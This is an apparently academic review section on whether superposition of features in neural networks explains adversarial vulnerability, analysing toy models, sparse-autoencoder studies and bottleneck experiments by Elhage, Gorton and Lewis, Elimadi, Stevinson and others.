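Adversarial training makes single units more stable even without a penalty on them. Zhang and colleagues found that all units changed less in their adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one, not just the units that were easiest to change. In the tenth convolutional layer, an attack at $8/255$ changed the average unit by 118% of its clean output in the ordinary network and by 42% in the adversarially trained one.

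Training that protects the final answer also stabilises the units, so it is difficult to credit stable units with the robustness of these networks. Adding a per-unit penalty to adversarial training is a cleaner test, and when Zhang and colleagues did this, the gain under PGD was only about 2 percentage points. Reported gains over ordinary networks are larger for methods that avoid adversarial training, but the attacks used to test those methods are the least convincing.

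The monkey recordings by Guo and colleagues give another reason to doubt that single units need to be much more stable. Units in adversarially trained networks were already slightly less sensitive to adversarial perturbations than the monkey's neurons. If the monkey's recognition does withstand these perturbations, making each unit in a network more stable would not reproduce how it does so.

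## Features that share neurons

Methods that stabilise single units, or sort them into robust and fragile groups, make most sense if each unit represents one feature. This is impossible when a layer represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition. Each unit then carries parts of several features, and rotating the layer cannot give every feature its own axis. Features in superposition can be much easier to attack than tests of single units suggest. Some researchers argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

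### A toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data to find out when superposition occurs. The input $x$ is simply a list of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ units, with $m<n$, and then tries to recover it:

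$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Training lowers the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$. The column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Before the bias $b$ and the ReLU, the network's reading of feature $i$ is

$$W_i\cdot h = \|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\ne i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j .$$

If $W_i$ has length 1, the first term is the feature's true value. The sum is interference, the false signal from other features whose directions overlap with $W_i$.

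If every feature is always active, interference distorts every reading, so the network represents only as many features as it has units, at right angles, and leaves out the rest. If features are sparse, few are active at once, so interference is usually small, and a negative bias lets the ReLU remove small false signals. The network then represents extra features. As sparsity increases, it first arranges them in opposite (antipodal) pairs, with $W_i=-W_j$. An active feature produces a negative reading for its partner, which the ReLU turns into zero, so errors arise only when both are active.

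### Moving one feature by nudging others

Suppose a layer has 100 units and represents 101 features. Each of the first 100 features has its own unit. The last feature, "dog", has a weight of 0.1 on every unit, so its direction also has length 1 and overlaps with each of the others by 0.1. The bias for "dog" is $-0.3$. On a clean input without a dog, the reading for "dog" is still zero when up to three other features are fully active. A dog alone gives a reading of 0.7.

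Suppose an attacker takes an input in which every feature is zero and raises all 101 of them by 0.1. Each unit rises by 0.11, of which 0.1 comes from its own feature and 0.01 from "dog". But the reading for "dog" rises by $0.1 + 100\times0.1\times0.1 = 1.1$, which leaves 0.8 after the bias. This is higher than the output for a real dog, even though 1.0 of the 1.1 came from features unrelated to dogs.

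Someone who tested the units one at a time would probably call them all stable, because none can move by more than 0.11, about a ninth of what its own feature can contribute. Testing the whole layer reveals the problem, because the 100 small movements combine into a shift of length 1.1, entirely in the "dog" direction.

This attack uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget. An $\ell_2$ attacker can change a reading by at most $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the feature's vector of overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself. For "dog" this length is only $\sqrt{1+100\times0.1^2}=\sqrt2$, so an $\ell_2$ attacker gains much less from the shared units. The gain grows as more features share the same units. If the directions of $n$ features are spread as evenly as possible over $m$ dimensions, the squares of one feature's overlaps add up to $n/m$. With 100 features in 20 units, a typical overlap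 is 0.2, and an $\ell_2$ attacker can move each reading $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times as far as in a layer without superposition, which makes the squared error five times as large.

Elhage and colleagues measured the effect in trained models, with $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, as expected from this calculation. They built the attacks directly from the overlaps because the ReLUs in very sparse models output zero 99% of the time, so the gradient is usually zero and can't guide an attack. More training data wouldn't remove this weakness, since superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited sparse data.

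In these models, the attacker changes the features themselves. An attacker of an image classifier can change only the pixels, and a small change to the pixels may not push a hundred overlapping features in the required directions at once. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition matters for adversarial examples in practice.

### What causes what in the toy models

Gorton and Lewis took the stronger position in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 units, and varied how often features were active, from always to 10% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition, and vulnerability to a one-step $\ell_2$ gradient attack rose with it, except for one dip where the features formed opposite pairs. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between vulnerability and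 features per dimension was about 0.99.

This experiment changes superposition only indirectly, by varying how sparse the data are. Sparser data also mean fewer active features in each input and a smaller attack, because the attack budget was 10% of the average input length. Gorton and Lewis argue that fewer active features should make a model look more robust, since fewer ReLUs let the gradient through, so the true effect of superposition may be larger than the measured one. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't replace an experiment that holds the data fixed.

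In their second experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The number of features per dimension fell, and in the pair of models they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice the average interference of the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore reduces superposition in this setting, but this doesn't show that the reduction makes the models robust. At the same level of superposition, adversarially trained models were often more robust than ordinary ones, so something else must have contributed. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable than others.

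Features per dimension could also fall without the model representing fewer features. The measure is the sum of the squared weights in $W$ divided by the number of units, so a feature whose direction has length 1 adds 1 to the sum. The toy model uses the same $W$ to compress and recover the features, so it can't shrink the weights in one step and compensate by enlarging them in the other. But adversarial training could still favor slightly shorter directions. If all the lengths fell from 1 to 0.9, the measure would fall by 19% even though the model still represented every feature.

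### Which features adversarial training drops

Elimadi counts features more directly in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, published in August 2026. The toy model again has 20 units and 100 features, and a feature counts as dropped if its direction has a length below 0.01. Elimadi argues that superposition falls because adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, leaving fewer to share the units.

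To test this, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 and called them robust. He multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels. The ordinary network dropped no features at the two highest levels, 0.88 and 0.90.

The match is perfect, but the data make this almost inevitable. The attack budget is 10% of the average input length. At a sparsity of 0.9, every active value lies between 0.9 and 1 before the multiplication, and about three of the large features are active in each input. The average length is therefore about 9.4 and the budget about 0.9. The small features never exceed 0.2. About seven of them are active at once, with a combined length of about 0.5, so an attacker can erase them all with little more than half the budget. The full budget could instead make an absent small feature appear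 at more than four times its maximum size.

Dropping the small features also adds very little to the network's error. Missing a feature with a value of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the squared error, while missing one with a value of 6 adds 36. In a classifier, a small feature could predict the label perfectly, and dropping it would then increase the error a lot. The toy model has no separate label, so "non-robust" here means small, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define it by how well a feature predicts the label under attack. Elimadi acknowledges that the experiment only approximates their definition.

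The choice of sparsity levels also limits the result, which shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is. Elimadi restricted the experiments to levels between 0.78 and 0.90 because adversarial training consistently drops more features than standard training in that range. At 0.7 and below, both kinds of network drop most features, and at 0.98 and above, both represent all of them.

An earlier experiment in the same paper counts against the explanation. All 100 features in that experiment had the same range of values, so by design none was less robust than another. Adversarial training still made the network drop more features. Crowding alone therefore seems to be enough to cause the effect, and the division into robust and non-robust features may only determine which ones the network drops first.

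Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfere more with other features than the kept features do. This comparison is hard to interpret, because a dropped feature's vector has almost no length, and its angle to the other vectors may be close to arbitrary. The printed formula also uses $WW^\top$, which compares the 20 units with each other, instead of the $W^\top W$ needed to compare the 100 features.

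### Attacks that follow the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) study classification instead of reconstruction. They treat the weight vectors of a classifier's last layer, one per class, as the features, so they don't have to guess the feature directions. In their synthetic task, the input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into fewer units than there are classes, $h=W_e x$, and computes the score of class $c$ as $w_c\cdot h$.

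A perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead of class $t$ over class $s$ by $(w_t-w_s)\cdot W_e\delta$. The best $\ell_2$ attack therefore points in the direction

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

In the trained networks, evidence for a class enters the layer along roughly the same direction used to compute its score. The attack therefore changes the evidence for any class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. If the class vectors are at right angles, this change is zero for every class except $s$ and $t$. If they overlap, the attacker can also exploit evidence for unrelated classes.

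The perturbations PGD found were almost parallel to those given by this formula. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units. This close match mainly shows that PGD works well, because the formula gives the best such attack on any linear network, with or without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also cautions that an attack formula is not enough to show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

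A better test varies how much features have to share neurons. When there were as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every perturbation that changed the prediction also changed the correct label. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, at a perturbation budget of 0.2.

| | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
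|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 units | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Adding classes also gives the attacker more wrong answers to choose from, but this can't be the whole explanation, because robust accuracy is higher with ten classes in five units (87.2%) than with six classes in two (31.0%). These results are the clearest causal evidence that crowding makes a network vulnerable, because the experimenters set the number of classes and units themselves, though the network was very simple.

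Stevinson and colleagues also use superposition to explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs for different classes were uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their class vectors differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

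The paper proves that two of these networks share the same best attacks if one layer is a rotation of the other. But such networks also compute exactly the same scores for every input, and any two networks that do so share the same best attacks, whether or not a rotation relates them. More interestingly, the experiment shows that correlations in the data can push separately trained networks towards the same arrangement of features.

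### A bottleneck in an image classifier

To test the theory on images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2/255$. The overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between class vectors. The correlation is between the attack's effect on each uninvolved class and the effect predicted from the overlaps.

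| Units for 10 classes | Overlap | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The correlation also rose from 0.14 to 0.79 without a bottleneck when strong weight decay made the layer vary in fewer directions, reducing its effective dimensions from 29 to six.

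Much of this correlation arises because the class scores are linear in the output $h$ of the two-unit layer. If the attack changes $h$ by $\Delta h$, the score of class $c$ changes by $w_c\cdot\Delta h$. An attack that moves $h$ along $w_t-w_s$ therefore changes every other class's score in proportion to the overlap between that class's weight vector and $w_t-w_s$. With only two units, there are few other directions in which the attack can move $h$.

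The last column of the table is a bigger problem for the claim that superposition causes vulnerability. The overlap fell fivefold, but robust accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points. Of the images that the network classified correctly when clean, it misclassified 80% under attack with two units and 85% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues interpret the flat robust accuracy as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50% to 77% as the layer widened. But the flat robust accuracy also suggests that the overlaps in this layer have little influence on whether an attack succeeds, even if they influence which other classes it disturbs.

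Gorton and Lewis say that they have no method for changing superposition in real networks, so they can't test how it affects robustness there. The bottleneck comes close to such a method for one layer, and it hardly changed robustness. Superposition in earlier layers could still affect robustness. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

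### Estimating features with sparse autoencoders

In the hidden layers of a trained network, nobody knows the true features. Researchers often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first network's activations. It turns a layer's output $h$ into a longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad h'=W_{\text{dec}}z.$$

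The training loss is $\|h-h'\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$, and the second term pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry of $z$ is an estimated feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Another version keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$ for each input.

Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ImageNet classifiers that had undergone adversarial training with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They allowed 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. At each setting, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with less error. They concluded that robust networks have less superposition, because a layer that packs in more features should be harder to reconstruct from only a few of them.

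They say that they have no other hypothesis for the lower error, but there is at least one. The units of an adversarially trained network may simply vary together more. Nanda and colleagues found that a random 10% of the units in such a network closely resembled the full layer. A layer that varies in fewer directions is easier to rebuild from a few features, however many features share its units. (There is also an error in the description of the network, which the paper calls a ResNet18 but gives layer widths of 256 to 2,048, the widths of a ResNet-50.)

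Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different result with another measure. They calculate each estimated feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and define the number of effective features as

$$F=2^{H(p)},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the shares in bits. Ten equally active features give $F=10$. Four features with shares of $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and $1/8$ have an entropy of 1.75 bits, so $F\approx3.4$. A layer counts as being in superposition if $F$ is larger than its number of units. In toy models where the true weights were available, the estimate from the autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with the value calculated from the weights.

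Adversarial training raised $F$ in some cases and reduced it in others. On digit and clothing images, $F$ rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while networks with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper layers gained many. This pattern was weaker in narrower versions of the network. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features to become robust, and that networks without it must lose some.

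The two sets of results may be compatible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Bereska and colleagues would expect features to disappear on a task this hard. A higher $F$ also doesn't necessarily mean more superposition. For example, a layer of 512 units that goes from 100 effective features to 200 still has room to give each one its own orthogonal direction. $F$ depends only on how evenly the activation is divided among the estimated features, not on the angles between them, so it doesn't measure how much interference an attacker could use. Still, the results are evidence against a simple rule that a network must represent fewer features to become robust.

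### Estimated features under attack

Replacing units with estimated features doesn't guarantee that the new features are robust. In the last stage of an ImageNet network, Gorton and Lewis found an average of 126 active features on clean images, 128 under the fast gradient sign method and 351 under PGD. They expected this increase because an attack that exploits interference has to nudge many features at once. But the autoencoder might also activate more features on any input unlike its training data. Random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison.

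Stevinson and colleagues ran an exploratory test on a CLIP image model, using an autoencoder that estimates 49,152 features from 768 units. They attacked images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.02, replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and ran the remaining layers. At layers 2, 5 and 8, the network still classified 99% of clean images correctly but only 1% or 2% of the attacked ones. The attack must therefore change the estimated features enough to cause these errors. At layer 11, the reconstruction restored the correct classification for 11% of the attacked images but lowered clean accuracy to 86%.

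These tests measure all the estimated features together. To measure the robustness of one feature, we could use the movability measure of Guo and colleagues, with $z_i$ in place of a unit's output, and search for the image perturbation that moves it furthest. But that measure divides by the standard deviation, which would make most estimated features look fragile because they are rarely active.

### More features or more crowding

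Superposition may also be linked to vulnerability because a network that has to learn more features gives an attacker more features to use, even if interference does no harm. This would fit the view that adversarial examples come from useful non-robust features, but the toy models of reconstruction don't support this explanation. If all the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles, an $\ell_2$ attacker can cause a squared error of $\epsilon^2$, whether there are ten features or a thousand. The comparison between ten classes in five units and six classes in two units also suggests that crowding matters more than the number of features. Nobody has separated the effects of crowding and feature count as cleanly in real networks.

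If narrow layers force features to share units, and sharing causes vulnerability, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. One reply is that the superposition account doesn't predict this difference, because two networks that learn the same features with the same total number of units could have similar amounts of superposition. The counterargument is that each layer has to pass on the information that later layers use, so a narrow layer must hold more of it per unit.

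The counterargument is reasonable, but information per unit isn't the same as interference, and depth can affect robustness in other ways. Without measurements of superposition in both kinds of network, the finding is only weak evidence against the account, though it does make it harder to argue that robustness depends mainly on dense packing.

Small harmful overlaps can also arise when there are enough units for all the directions. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, gradient descent still adds a little of every direction to each unit, and an attacker exploits the sum of these small additions in the same way. Interference in a vulnerable network is therefore not necessarily caused by superposition.

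The superposition account also has to explain why networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. In the toy model, the strongest attack on a feature includes a small change to that feature. Like leaked robust signals, this change could help a new network learn from random targets but not from deterministic ones. The 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues found with deterministic targets therefore still seems to require features that are both useful and easy to move.
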